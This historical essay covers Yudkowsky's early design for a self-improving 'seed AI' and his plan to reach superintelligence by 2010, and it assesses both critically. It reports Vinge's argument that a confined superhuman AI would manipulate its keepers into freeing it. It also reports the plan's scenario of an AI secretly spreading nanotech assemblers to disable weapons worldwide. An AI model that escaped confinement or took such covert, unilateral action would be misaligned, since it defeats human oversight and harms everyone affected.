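# Eliezer Yudkowsky's early plan to build a self-improving AI: "Coding a Transhuman AI" and "The Plan to Singularity", 1998 to 2001

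## The two documents and the ideas behind them

*Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) and *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) are two long documents that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an independent American writer, published on the web. The first is a design for an artificial intelligence that would improve itself by rewriting its own program. The second is a plan for building it, and covers which software to write in which order, what kind of institute to found, where the money might come from, and how to keep politicians from interfering. Yudkowsky wanted the work finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He expected the result to be a superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability, and he thought that without one humanity would probably destroy itself.

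The documents are long out of date as engineering. The *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a list on the discussion site LessWrong, treats everything Yudkowsky wrote on AI before 2006 as obsolete. The documents are of interest now because Yudkowsky became one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and in 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a moratorium on further AI training runs. LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* places his change of mind at roughly 2000 to 2003. The two documents come from just before it, and they record in unusual detail how someone who took superintelligence entirely seriously could conclude that it should be built quickly.

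### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

Much of the reasoning goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

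Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, quoted this passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy with evolution that this would be a break in history rather than one more invention. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations far faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge called the event the Singularity, a point at which our old models of the world stop working. John von Neumann had used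 the word in conversation decades earlier, though Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and did not believe that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would, given years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also had little faith in building rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competition would then favour the more dangerous models. Vinge, who had given Yudkowsky the idea of the Singularity, published this pessimistic case five years before Yudkowsky published his design.

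Vinge also saw several possible routes to superhuman intelligence, including computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, since in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. Yudkowsky concluded the opposite, and in the plan he calls AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity.

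The larger change was in what he thought one should do about it. Vinge had argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, took the existing word "Singularitarian", which had meant someone who believes that a singularity is coming, and redefined it as someone who works to bring one about. He had already put the distinction more briefly in a June 1999 post, *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project*: "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals." (Much later, on his own website, Yudkowsky advised readers to forget the word "Singularity" altogether, because it had picked up too many other meanings.)

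### Seed AI

Yudkowsky planned to reach his goal by building what he called a seed AI. In *Re: AI* (1999), a mailing-list post of 24 November, he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture, meaning the program's overall organisation. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. The cycle ends when the AI reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which Yudkowsky meant nanotechnology.

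In the same post he said that he had invented the term, and he probably did. The September 1998 announcement of the design document already lists "The Art of Seed AIs" among several joking alternative titles. LessWrong's *Seed AI* also credits him, but Yudkowsky founded that site, so it is hardly an independent source.

The idea is much older than the name. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes software that improves itself as a dream of computer scientists since the field began. LessWrong's entry goes back to Arthur Samuel, who in 1959 described machine learning as giving computers the ability to learn without explicit programming. That is a fairly distant ancestor, since a program can learn a great deal without changing the code that does the learning. Yudkowsky pointed to a closer one, Eurisko, a program by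 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that developed its own rules of thumb in fields from game-playing to chip design. In the plan, Yudkowsky calls Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already outdoes every human at everything, so by definition it can improve on human designs. A seed AI, by contrast, starts out less intelligent than a human. This makes the project feasible for ordinary programmers, but it also means the program's ability to improve on their work is no longer guaranteed. It may be unable to do much for its own code, or it may improve the code a little and then stop.

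Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropy Institute, raised a related doubt about a later stage. He fully expected human-level AI at some point, but doubted that it would lead immediately to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, answered that this depends on feedback. More intelligence lets the AI make its own code more efficient, and more efficient code yields more intelligence from the same hardware. The process runs away if each round produces a gain large enough to sustain the next, but the AI gets stuck if the gains shrink. He wrote the efficiency gained per unit of added intelligence as de/di, and said the AI has "bottlenecked" where this falls close to zero.

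Yudkowsky guessed that the worst bottleneck would come early, before the AI understood its own architecture, and that once past it the AI would overtake humans without pausing at their level. He attached "no great force" to this guess, and even gave More an argument against it, that all humans operate at about the same level of intelligence, which might mark a ceiling for any mind. He replied that human brains do not redesign themselves, so their history is weak evidence about a machine that does. That is a fair point against a ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect runaway improvement. Nobody had measured the curve, so de/di described the disagreement more than it helped settle it. In his later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky still identified the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue, and agreed that very little had been done to treat Good's thesis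 formally.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The other technology the plan depends on is molecular nanotechnology, which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler made famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. It means building things by placing individual molecules where one wants them. The central device is the "assembler", a machine of molecular size that could build almost any product, including more assemblers. Because assemblers could copy themselves, a few could in principle become a very large number in a short time. Nobody had built an assembler. According to the plan, *Wired* quoted Drexler in 1995 as expecting the technology in 2015.

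Yudkowsky considered nanotechnology, used as a weapon, the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, which is why he was in a hurry to build AI. Nanotechnology is also the last step in his definition of seed AI, where a mind that has so far existed only on computers gains the means to act on the physical world. He feared nanotechnology in the hands of governments but expected a superintelligence to use it on humanity's behalf.

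Vinge reports that Drexler, too, expected superhuman intelligences in the near future and regarded them as a threat to the human status quo, but believed that people could confine them and examine their results safely. So a reader of this literature in the late 1990s could find the danger, a proposed precaution, and Vinge's reasons for thinking the precaution would fail.

### The Extropians list

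Yudkowsky worked out his ideas on the Extropians mailing list. Its members were mostly libertarian technology enthusiasts and transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. They included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the programmer Hal Finney and Max More. In *Singularitarians* (1999), Yudkowsky described the list at its best as very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". From 6 to 19 September 1998, its members debated Vinge's Singularity at length. Fifteen of the messages survive in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). In the first, Finney considers whether humans could understand posthumans any better than insects understand us.

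Yudkowsky turned nineteen that month. He was self-taught, with no university post and no institute supporting him. He wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life when he read a sentence about the coming singularity in the Vinge collection *True Names*.

He had been writing on the subject for about two years. *Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996) announced two essays that he published at seventeen. In one, he insisted that minds smarter than ours are incomprehensible to us, and offered "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life. The other was a guide to enhancing human intelligence with existing technology, so he had not yet ruled out Vinge's biological route. By September 1998 he thought he had got large parts of the first essay wrong. In *What needs doing* (1999), a post of 23 March,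 he gave up on the biological route as a practical project because he thought the US Food and Drug Administration would prohibit it.

In the same post, Yudkowsky asked for a foundation with a few million dollars of seed money. It could hire him and perhaps a few others to turn the document into something programmers could write, and then recruit volunteers in numbers he compared to the Manhattan Project. No such foundation existed. Two weeks later he set up the Singularitarian mailing list for people who wanted to act. He approved each member personally and said openly that he would relax the standards for a millionaire. The charter ruled out discussing whether a future is desirable in principle. Members could cite a moral principle only briefly, either to oppose a specific proposal or to recommend it as a good thing to popularise. People who wanted to argue about whether to build a superintelligence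 at all had to do so on the Extropians list.

### Publication and surviving texts

*Coding a Transhuman AI* began as a reply to More. Yudkowsky was trying to describe the properties of an AI that would decide More's question when he realised that they needed a page of their own. On 7 September 1998 he announced a temporary version, 210K long and about half complete, in case the finished page took another two weeks. It took far longer, and in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), a post of 2 June, he was still directing readers to the temporary address. He had not yet started building the AI, but was designing a programming language in which people might one day write it.

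The plan grew out of that language. In the early hours of 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky saw what he took to be a direct path from the language to a program that improves programs, and from there to the Singularity. By late June he had started writing "The Path to Singularity". He released it as *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) on 1 January, as a single 403K file, and two days later it had reached version 1.0.2, according to *Re: Congratulations Eliezer!* (2000). A new version of the design followed on 18 May. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave its length as 180K and told the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived", but conceded that what he had published was only the beginning. In a notice to Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute (*Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*), he said he expected to extend the paper considerably.

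The 1998 design is now hard to find in full. Most of what is known about it comes from the table of contents in the announcement and from *Singularity Analysis*, a companion document of about 65K in which Yudkowsky summarises and quotes the design. He announced the companion an hour after the design.

"The Plan to Singularity" is better preserved, though the copy in circulation is damaged. It is version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001, and has about 220,000 characters. Some of the shortfall from 403K is probably web formatting, but much of it is missing text. The reference numbers for more than three hundred footnotes remain, but the notes are gone. Many lists are also missing, including the itemised cost estimates, of which only the totals remain. The text stops partway through an appendix on deadlines, just as Yudkowsky is about to explain why the limitations that made nuclear war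 unlikely do not apply to nanotechnological weapons, whose danger is a central premise of the plan.

The copy also mixes material from different dates. Yudkowsky added notes after he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, saying that much of the plan was obsolete. Under the heading on how to start an institute, he wrote, "It's been initiated." Smaller revisions are harder to spot than these notes because the version history was in the missing part at the end of the document.

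## How the self-improving AI was meant to work

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called More's doubt about a quick jump from human-level to superhuman AI the best objection raised in the debate, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and could therefore be answered. He thought the answer depended on how the AI was built. A program that could only tune its existing parts would probably stall, but one that understood its own structure might design better parts.

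The 1998 text is hard to find, so any account of Yudkowsky's design has to be reconstructed from the contents list in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a summary in *The Plan to Singularity*, and his answers to questions on the mailing list.

### Domdules

Yudkowsky thought a real mind would need a great deal of original design, not just "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", as he put it in the plan. He thought AI researchers had adopted such simple theories in the 1950s and 1960s because nothing more ambitious would run on their computers.

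Yudkowsky's basic building block was the domdule, short for "domain module", a part of the AI specialised for one subject. He took the idea from human vision. The neuroscientist David Marr had worked out how a system could turn a flat pattern of light into a model of solid objects in steps, extracting simple features first and more complex ones later. In his post of 2 June 1999, Yudkowsky credited Marr with inventing domdules in advance.

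In the plan, Yudkowsky lists four things that a domdule enables the AI to do within its subject:

- Represent: hold data structures that mirror the basic elements of the subject.
- Notice: detect simple facts about those elements, such as similarities, relations and likely next events. Small pieces of code called codelets attach these facts to the data as notes.
- Understand: connect the facts with the AI's goals, so that it knows what something is for and how it fits into a larger design.
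- Invent: start from a goal and create a design that fulfils it.

These tasks are also what Yudkowsky meant by "understand" when he claimed that a seed AI understands its own source code. When a list member asked in November 1999 how anyone could make a program understand something, Yudkowsky referred him to this part of the design.

The domdules work on a shared world-model, so each can use the others' results. Yudkowsky called some of them architectural. These deal with matters that come up in every subject, such as cause and effect, similarity and goals. In his example, a company wants to analyse its cash flow. A programmer writes a domdule describing how cash flow behaves, and the architectural domdules supply the general reasoning. If the AI has already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it should soon be able to look for them in the company's accounts.

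Yudkowsky knew that the difficult part would be making the domdules work together. He expected two domdules in the first version to cooperate only if whoever wrote one knew about the other, or if both could communicate through the domdule for causes. Only much later versions would learn the connections themselves.

The AI also had to reason about its own reasoning. The contents list includes a section called "Reflexive reasoning: Self-awareness and will", but the clearest surviving explanation is in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a paper that grew out of the design. It describes an imagined AI called Aisa that keeps track of which rules of thumb it uses, when, and with what result. If Aisa finds that a certain kind of thinking helps with certain problems, it can give that kind of thinking more computing time when such problems come up. Aisa's model of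 itself then has practical effects, unlike a data structure that is merely labeled "Aisa".

### Fixing a slow loop

Suppose the AI keeps its rules of thumb in one long list. Each time it meets a problem, its code loops through the whole list to find the relevant rules. This works with fifty rules, but with a million the AI spends most of its time searching.

The domdule for source code represents the loop, the list, the comparison inside the loop, and the order of execution. Its codelets then detect that the loop runs once for every rule, that almost all the comparisons fail, and that the list is usually the same as last time.

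An AI that understands the code knows that the loop exists to fetch the rules on a given subject, and that nothing else in the program depends on the order in which the loop examines them. It can also see that the delay matters, because it fetches rules whenever it thinks about anything.

To invent a solution, the AI starts from the goal of fetching the same rules without looking at all the others. It designs an index by subject, with a small routine that updates it whenever a new rule arrives. It checks that the index returns the same rules as the old loop, then replaces the loop.

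An ordinary optimising compiler, which translates source code into fast machine code, might speed up each comparison, but it would normally leave the search in place because it has no record of what the search is for. The AI's repair also speeds up all its thinking, including its thinking about its own code, which makes the next repair a little easier. Yudkowsky's argument for a rapid rise in intelligence depends on the size of this gain.

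### The codic cortex

Yudkowsky called the domdule for source code a "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. People have no equivalent for code, and in the plan he compares a human programmer to a blind painter who has to paint pixel by pixel. He thought code would be an AI's natural environment. In the June 1999 post, he rejected the suggestion that an AI would need an artificial world to practise in, arguing that code was already richer than any environment people had seen.

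In May 2000, Hal Finney, a sympathetic reader, asked what the codic cortex would do and how intelligent it was supposed to be, and complained that the new version of the design did not make this clear. Billy Brown, another list member, replied that it was a collection of specialised tools, such as a system for modelling software components and a library of code generators. Programmers could add them one at a time, and each would make the AI somewhat better at writing code.

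"A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code," Yudkowsky wrote in *What is a codic cortex?* (2000). A human reads a program line by line, forms an idea of what it should do, and eventually reasons about that idea instead of the program. The AI would take in as much of the code at once as its working memory allowed, and a missing safety check would stand out to it as a knife's edge does to the eye. One way to achieve this, he suggested, was to run each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, which would give the AI a statistical picture of what the line did.

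By this account the codic cortex is useless on its own, as an eye would be without a brain. Yudkowsky pointed out that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best-known chess player, has no chess cortex, only an ordinary visual cortex and the powerful concepts he has formed about what he sees on the board. The AI would still need a way to form such concepts about code.

### Eurisko

The closest thing to a working model was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It combined general rules of thumb with models of particular subjects. The rules were stored as data that the program could take apart and change, so it could apply rules to other rules and improve the way it looked for improvements. Its best-known success came in 1981, when a fleet that Lenat designed with its help won a national tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller.

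In the plan, Yudkowsky called Eurisko the only attempt anyone had made at a true artificial mind. He found this "oddly comforting", since it meant there was no long history of failure to explain. He also thought that matching Eurisko would be enough for the first stages of his project.

But Eurisko stalled. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky says that its acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new domains for itself, the equivalent of building new domdules. It could improve its rules within a subject that Lenat had set up. Yudkowsky took this as a precedent for the bottleneck he expected a seed AI to hit before it understood its own architecture. By 2002 he was a little more cautious, noting that Eurisko's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. He still thought them significant, and was surprised that almost nobody had reused the design. He guessed that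 this was because Lenat's source code was not open and the system was too complicated to rebuild quickly.

Eurisko is rather awkward evidence for a rapid takeoff. It shows that a program can improve some of its own methods, but it is the one historical example of this, and it stopped improving well below human intelligence.

### The argument for a sharp rise

Yudkowsky called the finished seed AI Elisson. In the plan, he wanted its builders to explain every part of it, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the design document, in a form it could understand and manipulate. Its goal would be "better thinking", which he took to mean representing, predicting and manipulating reality more successfully.

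In *Singularity Analysis*, the feedback between intelligence (i) and efficiency (e) also involves the computing power available to the AI. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of computing power. In the short run that power is fixed or capped, so rapid growth has to come from efficiency.

The argument is easier to follow with a multiplier, which Yudkowsky describes in words. Suppose the AI becomes more intelligent by a small amount Δi. Its efficiency rises by (de/di) × Δi, and the extra efficiency raises its intelligence again, by r × Δi, where

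r = (di/de at fixed power) × (de/di from better code).

If r stays at 0.5, each gain is half the one before, and the gains add up to twice the original improvement. If r stays at 0.9, they add up to ten times the original, but the process still stops. If r is 1 or more, each gain is at least as large as the last, and the process continues until r changes. Yudkowsky called the start of this the "Transcend Point". At a later "Singularity Point", the AI is also intelligent enough to increase its own power, for instance through better circuits or nanotechnology.

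The AI's progress near human level depends partly on hardware. Yudkowsky considered that a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then learned to use its hardware as efficiently as the brain does, it could maintain its old level of intelligence with 1% of that power and use the other 99% to become more intelligent. A clumsy first design could therefore lead to a more violent takeoff than an elegant one.

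He also described the opposite case, in which human programmers might be so efficient that the AI reached human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power, with no spare hardware and no obvious way to improve its code. It could then stay at the human level for years, through two or three further doublings of computing power. He thought ten years was the upper limit. Yudkowsky's model therefore allows for something close to More's scenario.

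In *Human AI to superhuman*, the short version he posted to the list, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards, rather than a steady increase". The snap would end only when the AI could develop nanotechnology.

In the plan, Yudkowsky concludes from this curve that there is "very little chance" of getting a merely human-equivalent AI. If that happened anyway, the project would have to go public and hope for the best. He also argues that human-level intelligence should bring a sharp jump in programming ability, because Cro-Magnons (modern humans) are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. This comparison is not strong evidence, since Neanderthals died out long before computers existed.

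### Does the argument answer More?

Yudkowsky's best reply to More was that a "human-level" AI, one with every human ability, would also have a computer's speed and precision, a combination he called "the AI Advantage". He asked readers to imagine Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. This player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, "blink out for a fraction of a second", and come back having examined a million moves. An AI programmer with the same advantage would be far better at programming than the people who wrote it.

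This makes it plausible that an AI with all human abilities would be superhuman in some important ways. But More doubted that it would quickly become drastically superhuman, which requires r to stay high. The AI Advantage raises the AI's starting ability, but we can't infer from it how fast good ideas for further improvement run out.

The plan itself contains signs of diminishing returns. In one stage, AIs around the world exchange improvements to their code, and Yudkowsky worries that they might find all the "easy wins" in the first two days and that nothing interesting would happen after that. In a later stage, the AI can rewrite much of its own program. He expects this to produce a superbly optimised design, but probably not a new kind of design. To go further, the AI would need a "fundamental spark of creativity", which the programmers would add when they build Elisson.

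Yudkowsky argues that a search through all possible designs could in theory find any innovation, so a self-modifying mind that understands search should be able to innovate in practice. The argument has a large gap, because most of the difficulty lies in making an impossibly large search feasible.

*Singularity and the codic cortex*, a later post on the Foresight Institute's website, disputed the argument on the grounds that people are already improving exponentially as programmers. They invent new languages and algorithms, and a few lines of code now do the work of a box of punched cards in the 1970s. They improve by learning new ideas, without needing to rearrange their neurons, and the author had seen no argument that rearranging neurons would work better.

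The post's main objection is that programming is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could do it well only by solving the problem of general intelligence. Computers are good at the bookkeeping, but the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding the program's subject matter. The post cites the field of automatic programming, which tried to turn ordinary specifications into software and had disappeared by the end of the 1980s. It concludes that a mind is unlikely to have a special organ for programming that is much more efficient than the rest of it. To improve itself significantly, an AI would have to outdo a whole sector of specialists who had each spent a career on one technique.

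This criticism is only partly fair to the codic cortex, because Yudkowsky had said in 2000 that it perceives code while other parts of the mind do the inventing. The criticism is more serious for the takeoff argument. Better perception of code would help most with the bookkeeping, but the sharp rise requires a steady supply of new concepts, which Eurisko had failed to provide.

Yudkowsky considered the question open and debated it with Robin Hanson. Their exchanges fill much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff of this kind.

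### From domdules to five levels

Version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI", which came out in May 2000, seems to have divided the mind differently. In the January plan, a domdule handles everything from representing a subject to inventing things in it. By 24 May, Yudkowsky was describing "sensory modalities" that perceive and visualise, with separate layers above them that form concepts and make designs. He warned that these higher layers would never be flexible enough if programmers wrote them directly as code.

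He developed this into *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he wrote in 2002 as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute. It eventually appeared as a book chapter, *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). The 2002 version has five levels, each built on the one below:

1. Code, which corresponds to neurons in a human.
2. Sensory modalities, such as sight, or a sense for code in an AI. Programmers can write much of this level by hand.
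3. Concepts, such as "red" or "triangular", which the mind learns from experience and stores.
4. Thoughts, which combine concepts for a single occasion, much as a sentence combines words.
5. Deliberation, in which sequences of thoughts explain, predict, plan or design something.

Yudkowsky illustrates the middle levels by asking the reader to imagine a triangular light bulb. Most people can do this in about a second, although they have never seen one. The mind has to apply the shape of one concept to the image of another, turn a flat triangle into something solid, and perhaps round off the edges because sharp glass is dangerous. Older AI programs often stored "light bulb" only as a label linked to other labels, so they had nothing to perform these operations on.

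Yudkowsky thought that skipping levels in this way was the most damaging mistake in the history of AI. He compared it to teaching a computer arithmetic by listing the answers. A list of sums for every pair of 32-bit numbers would need eighteen billion billion entries, but a small circuit that works on individual bits can add any pair.

The paper is also more cautious about self-improvement. Yudkowsky now writes that programmers cannot rely on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". They have to build a working general intelligence first, and it will initially improve only small parts of itself, using measures of success that people supply. He concedes much to the sceptics about the early stages, but leaves open how fast the AI would improve later.

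### AI that improves AI in 2026

The AI systems that now write software came from a different kind of research. Companies train large neural networks on huge amounts of text and code, then train them further on tasks such as fixing bugs. Training improves a network's output by adjusting billions of numbers, and programmers don't write separate parts such as a codic cortex or a domdule for causes.

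This is close to the approach Yudkowsky had rejected, which combined fairly simple methods with a lot of hardware. In 2002 he described neural networks as useful tools that could not substitute for a complete mind. He allowed that they could be trained on any problem where the path to the solution was smooth enough for the available computing power. That condition proved much less restrictive than he expected once companies would spend billions on computers. He was right, though, that a mind should learn its concepts from experience, and that hand-written ones would be too poor.

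Elisson was also supposed to improve itself differently from modern AI, by reading and rewriting its own source code. The program that runs a modern language model is comparatively short, and most of the model's ability lies in its trained numbers, which neither people nor the model can read in any detail. So current models mostly improve AI by helping to build the next system, which then needs its own expensive training run. They write the training software, propose and run experiments, and produce or check training data.

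Even so, AI now does a very large share of the work. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the publication Transformer, cites a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download an open-source language model and train it further without help. The article still treated fully automated AI research as a future scenario. At the end of 2025, people were doing most AI research. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of the research.

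Each side of the codic cortex dispute was partly right. The Foresight Institute post expressed doubt that an AI would need a special organ for code, and general-purpose networks did learn to program without one. But the post also claimed that programming is about the hardest thing people do, which suggested that machines would master it late, and programming was among the first kinds of skilled work that AI did well. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to become a strong programmer before it matched people at everything else.

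More's question is harder to settle because AI did not reach human level in everything at once. It passed most people in programming and mathematics while remaining weaker elsewhere, so there was no single moment to check for a snap. Computing power also grew enormously along the way, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from AI improving AI.

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper describes stages of development that are a more useful measure of progress than the curve. In one stage, the AI has taken over a significant part of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. In the next, people and AI make roughly the same kinds of improvement, and the people are better at it. The leading laboratories in late 2026 are probably somewhere between these two stages.

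## The plan to reach superintelligence by 2010

Yudkowsky aimed for 2010 because he feared "nanowar" (war fought with nanotechnological weapons) and wanted a superintelligence to prevent it. His design described how an AI might improve itself but gave no reason to build one by a particular date.

### The deadline

Yudkowsky compared technologies by giving each one a date in "CRNS" time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". This is the date the technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and no rival technology came first. His date for uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, therefore assumes that nobody has nanotechnology to help with it.

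Three of the dates shaped the plan:

- Nanotechnology: 2010 or earlier, at even odds
- AI: 2020
- Uploading: 2040

Yudkowsky had previously given nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012, a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He moved the 2012 date earlier after reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments. His figure for AI was less formal. In a post of 1 September 1999, he said it was how long AI researchers would take to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things".

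Yudkowsky expected that, if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. He thought a determined effort could close this gap, because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. He ruled out uploading because it was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up. This reasoning led him to a target of 2010. He preferred 2005, which makes sense because if nanotechnology had even odds of arriving by 2010, a project that finished in 2010 would have about a 50% chance of being too late.

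In the plan, Yudkowsky described his 2010 target as "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play", not as the most likely date for reaching superintelligence. When he announced the plan, he added the condition "Assuming we get started soon".

The danger of nanotechnological weapons set the timetable for the rest of the plan, but Yudkowsky described it only loosely. He expected powerful organisations to develop the weapons as fast as possible, keep them from everyone else, and use them immediately for blackmail or attack. He thought most of the world's population would probably be casualties, with a significant chance that nobody would survive. But he admitted that he found it hard to visualise how this would happen, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each one.

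### Choosing between actions

Yudkowsky called the skill of changing the future "navigation". Its basic rule is to list the possible futures, estimate how likely each one is if you take a given action, multiply each probability by the value of that future, and add up the results. You then take the action with the highest total. He gave an example with two actions:

| | Nanowar | Singularity | Neither |
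|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

Suppose that a Singularity is worth S, that nanowar costs N, and that "neither" counts as zero. Then:

- Action 1 is worth 0.50S − 0.30N.
- Action 2 is worth 0.45S − 0.20N.

Action 2 gives up 0.05S and saves 0.10N, so it is better only if N is greater than S/2, meaning that nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. Someone who valued the Singularity highly enough would accept the extra risk of war.

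Yudkowsky said he never did the arithmetic. He thought that getting the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten was enough, and that people should decide some other way if small changes in the numbers altered the answer. His own example is borderline by this standard.

The comparison between the two actions becomes clearer given Yudkowsky's belief that the present state of the world cannot last and must end in either self-destruction or better minds. An outcome of "neither" then only postpones one of these. If the "neither" cases eventually divide in the same proportions as the others, action 1 leads to a Singularity 62.5% of the time and action 2 about 69% of the time, so action 2 is the better choice for anyone who prefers a Singularity to nanowar.

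In the plan, he applied this way of thinking to people who would rather reach the Singularity through uploading and might be tempted to sabotage AI research. He argued that fighting between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely, so he advised against sabotage even for people who were right to prefer uploading. He did not think humanity could safely be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

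### From a programming language to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky planned backwards from Elisson, the finished seed AI. He thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He therefore wanted to start an AI industry that would do most of the work, much as thousands of organisations had filled the Web with content after a few people created its basic standards. The core of the AI would be open-source, so that anyone could read and use the code and contribute improvements.

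The first product would be Flare, a programming language. Flare programs and their data would both be written in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information. People and AIs could then attach notes to any part of a program, such as a note that a certain number should never be negative. Programmers often keep such information only in their heads. Yudkowsky could have written the first AI in an existing language, Python, but he wanted to spend the first money on Flare because it was easier to build and explain than an AI. An early success would also give the project experience, contacts and credibility.

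The first version of Aicore, nicknamed Chrystalyn, would be a "crystalline" AI, made of hand-written parts that programmers could read. It would mainly help people write software, for example by spotting bugs or adapting programs to a different operating system. Yudkowsky avoided promising to replace human experts, an ambition he called "the shiny sparkly minefield of AI". Information technology accounted for half of US capital spending, according to the plan, so a tool that made software cheaper to develop could support an industry. Companies would write domdules for their own subjects, and volunteers would improve the shared core.

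This industry would supply the later stages with programmers and computing power, as well as material that the AIs had produced, shared through a "Planetary AI Pool". If a word processor learned that people who keep a diary like each entry to start with the date, it could put this rule in the pool, and other word processors could download it and try it.

The next major stage was a "self-optimizing compiler", an idea of Dan Clemmensen, a fellow Singularitarian. By then the AIs would have many domdules for understanding programs, and together these would form a compiler that could translate other languages into Flare and turn Flare into fast machine code. Programmers could then use a readable language without making their programs slower. More importantly for the plan, the AI could understand and improve all of its own code, down to the machine instructions. Yudkowsky also hoped that manufacturers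 would then put a thousand small processors on one chip, because existing programs could finally use them. That would make supercomputers much more powerful, but he did not rely on it because new hardware takes a long time to develop.

A third version of Aicore would start replacing the hand-written connections between domdules with learned ones. The institute would then build Elisson from the best available Aicore. It would start research on Elisson earlier, as soon as AI had gone mainstream and funding was available. Companies would have a reason to invest, since even small advances could go straight into their products.

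When Elisson seemed able to reach superintelligence, the institute would quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars. It would also have a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to develop full nanotechnology with this equipment in a couple of days, though he noted that he was not an expert and could be "totally off base". Assemblers would then spread secretly around the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

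Yudkowsky had imagined a slightly different ending in *>H: The next 100 months* (1999), a mailing-list post from that October. There, people all over the world donate their computers' spare capacity to the institute on 8 January 2008. The AI starts rewriting itself at 9 a.m. Eastern time, takes over the basement laboratory at 10, and brings about the Singularity at 2 p.m. By January 2000 he had dropped the worldwide network, mainly because it would be a tempting target for regulation and protest.

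The route was well designed for each stage to pay for the next. But it depended on a new programming language and several generations of AI software succeeding commercially, one after another, and most new languages never find many users. Yudkowsky also had to keep companies from splitting Flare and Aicore into incompatible versions, and to persuade users to adopt each new version that brought the software closer to a seed AI.

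### Schedule and budget

Yudkowsky called his development times "wild guesses". He hoped to release a first version of Flare within six months to a year. He expected Chrystalyn to do something impressive after two to three years, and to need another year of volunteer work before businesses could use it. He did not expect a substantial number of users for at least four years. He conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". If the AI gold rush had started by that four-year mark, he thought six more years should be enough for the rest.

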